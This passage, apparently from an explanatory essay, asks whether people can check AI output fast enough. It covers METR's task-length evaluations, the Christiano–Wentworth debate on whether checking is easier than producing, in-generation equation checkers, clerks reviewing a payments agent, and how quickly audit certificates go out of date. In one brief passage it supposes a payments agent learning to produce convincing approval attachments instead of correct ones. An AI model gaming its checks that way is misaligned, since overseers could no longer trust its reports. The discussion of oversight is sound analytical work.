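Evaluators of AI models have trouble keeping up too. METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. This requires tasks that the model sometimes fails, and METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its collection had relatively few that the newest models could not do. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that by April, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, that range spans about 15 months of progress.

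Adding longer tasks takes a lot of human work. If METR wanted three people to attempt each of 50 tasks that take 66 hours, it would need 9,900 hours of work, or more than five years for one full-time employee. The models would continue to improve in the meantime.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical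 arguments.

A computer can grade a programming exercise in seconds, but judging a proposed evaluation requires an expert to read it and think about it. Developers can also train models more easily on tasks that a computer can grade, so models may improve fastest where progress is easiest to measure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with automatic grading favour clear-cut tasks and therefore overstate what AI can do in messy real work. Rising scores on quickly graded tasks show progress on those tasks, but are weak evidence about work that takes experts days to judge.

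### Is checking easier than producing?

Backlogs would be easier to manage if checking work were always much quicker than producing it. Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate, argued in 2022 that checking is much easier than producing in almost every area of research and development. For example, making a timetable requires searching through a huge number of arrangements, while checking one only requires looking for clashes. If AI safety research is similar, people could let AI systems propose ideas and keep the good ones.

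John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, argued the same year that checking is not easier in general. Timetabling is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. For other problems, checking can be harder than finding a solution. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can check whether an arbitrary program halts. Checking is harder here because the checker must handle any program, while the programmer can choose one simple enough to understand.

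Wentworth also gave the example of single-hose portable air conditioners. They blow air out of the room, which draws warm air in through gaps around doors and windows. Buyers feel the cold air from the machine and may leave good reviews because they don't know to look for the warm air. Christiano disputed how much cooling these machines lose, but buyers could miss the loss whatever its size.

The disagreement depends largely on whether the checker has a complete list of what could be wrong. Mathematical proof comes closest to providing one. Because its rules are fixed, Lean can check in minutes a formal proof that took months to find. Proofs written for people can be much harder to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. A panel of referees spent years on it and reported that they were only 99% certain it was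 correct. Hales and colleagues then spent more than a decade producing a formal version that a computer could check.

Checking that a software patch fixes a known fault is easy, as Christiano's argument suggests, but checking that it introduces no new fault can take longer than writing the patch. Suppose a developer fixes the reused-number fault by making the agent reject any approval from a previous calendar year. A test with a reused number confirms in a second that the old fault has gone. But every January, the agent will refuse to pay bills that a manager approved in December. A reviewer can test for this immediately if they think of it, but otherwise may not find out until suppliers complain.

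Wentworth's argument is strongest for research plans. An experienced scientist can quickly reject a plan with no control group, and METR's staff could tell that the models' proposed evaluations were not useful. These examples show that experts can recognise some bad plans, but not that they would notice a subtle flaw in a persuasive one. It may take years to learn whether a new line of research was worth pursuing, and even then nobody may know what an alternative would have achieved.

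Even if checking work is easier than doing it, people may not keep up with AI systems. Suppose a person can check a piece of work in a tenth of the time they would need to produce it. If an AI system produces the work 100 times as fast as a person, it will produce ten times as much as one person can check.

### Cheap checks while the model is writing

Software can keep up with a model if the claims it checks are simple enough. The equation checker built by Elimelech and colleagues runs on an ordinary processor while the model keeps writing on a graphics processor, and each check takes about 25 milliseconds. Before prompting the model to redo a step, the checker deletes the text written after that step, on average fewer than 16 tokens (words or parts of words). Across the three models tested, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points and the answers became 6–7% longer.

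These checks add almost no delay, but they detect only some mistakes. Depending on the model, the checker found a false equation in 22–72% of the wrong answers. When it intervened, the models corrected only 21–51% of the wrong answers in which it could detect a fault. It can't detect a misread question or a mistake written in words. It can also raise false alarms because it doesn't take the question's assumptions into account. For example, it could reject √(x<sup>2</sup>) = x even if the question states that x is positive.

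InterWhen, another system from 2026, can handle less structured reasoning by using a copy of the model to pick out claims to check. Elimelech and colleagues point out that running the copy takes extra computation, which can slow the original model if the two share hardware.

### Ways to cope with slow checks

The company could hold every payment until a clerk has checked it, but clerks who miss half of the unapproved payments would still let that half through. At 1,000 payments a day and four minutes each, the checks would take about 67 hours a day, or roughly nine full-time clerks. If some were ill, suppliers would have to wait for their money. Holding payments also requires a final verdict, so a verifier that is right only in the limit would be no use.

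Checking only irreversible payments would take less time. If these were 2% of the total, the clerks would need 80 minutes a day. The company could let the other payments through and correct mistakes later, but only if it found them in time. If the bank can recall a transfer for up to three days, a check that takes five days finishes too late to recall it.

Somebody also has to decide which actions are irreversible, and a payment wrongly labelled as reversible would go through unchecked. Several reversible actions can add up to an irreversible one. The agent might change a supplier's bank details, which the company could easily change back, and then send a routine payment to the new account, which a thief could empty within an hour.

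Another possibility is to require outputs that are easy to check. Chip designers add circuits solely to make manufacturing faults easier to find, and Elimelech and colleagues suggest training language models to state intermediate claims that software can check. The payments agent could attach the number, date and amount of the approval to each proposed payment. If this cut each check from four minutes to 20 seconds, the same clerks could check 12 times as many payments. But the agent would have to do extra work, and it could learn to produce convincing attachments instead of correct ones. Some useful outputs, such as research plans, may have no version that is quick to check.

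Certificates could also go out of date. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on their assessment at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If an audit took that long and the developer replaced its model every 16 weeks, the certificate would cover the current model for at most five weeks. If the developer replaced the model every ten weeks, the certificate would be out of date before the auditor issued it.

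Choosing the date involves guesswork. Suppose each week brings a 10% chance of a change that invalidates the findings. The chance that they still hold is 81% after two weeks and 53% after six. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to depend on stated conditions as well as regular reassessment. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents. Automated monitoring would track changes in settings and behaviour.

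Frequent expiry means paying for more audits and sometimes having no valid certificate. A developer might also delay a security fix to keep its certificate, or describe a major update as minor. To make mislabelling harder, the certificate could specify which changes end it, such as any difference in the hash of the weights or in the agent's instructions. To avoid delaying urgent fixes, it could remain valid for a short period while the auditor checks them.
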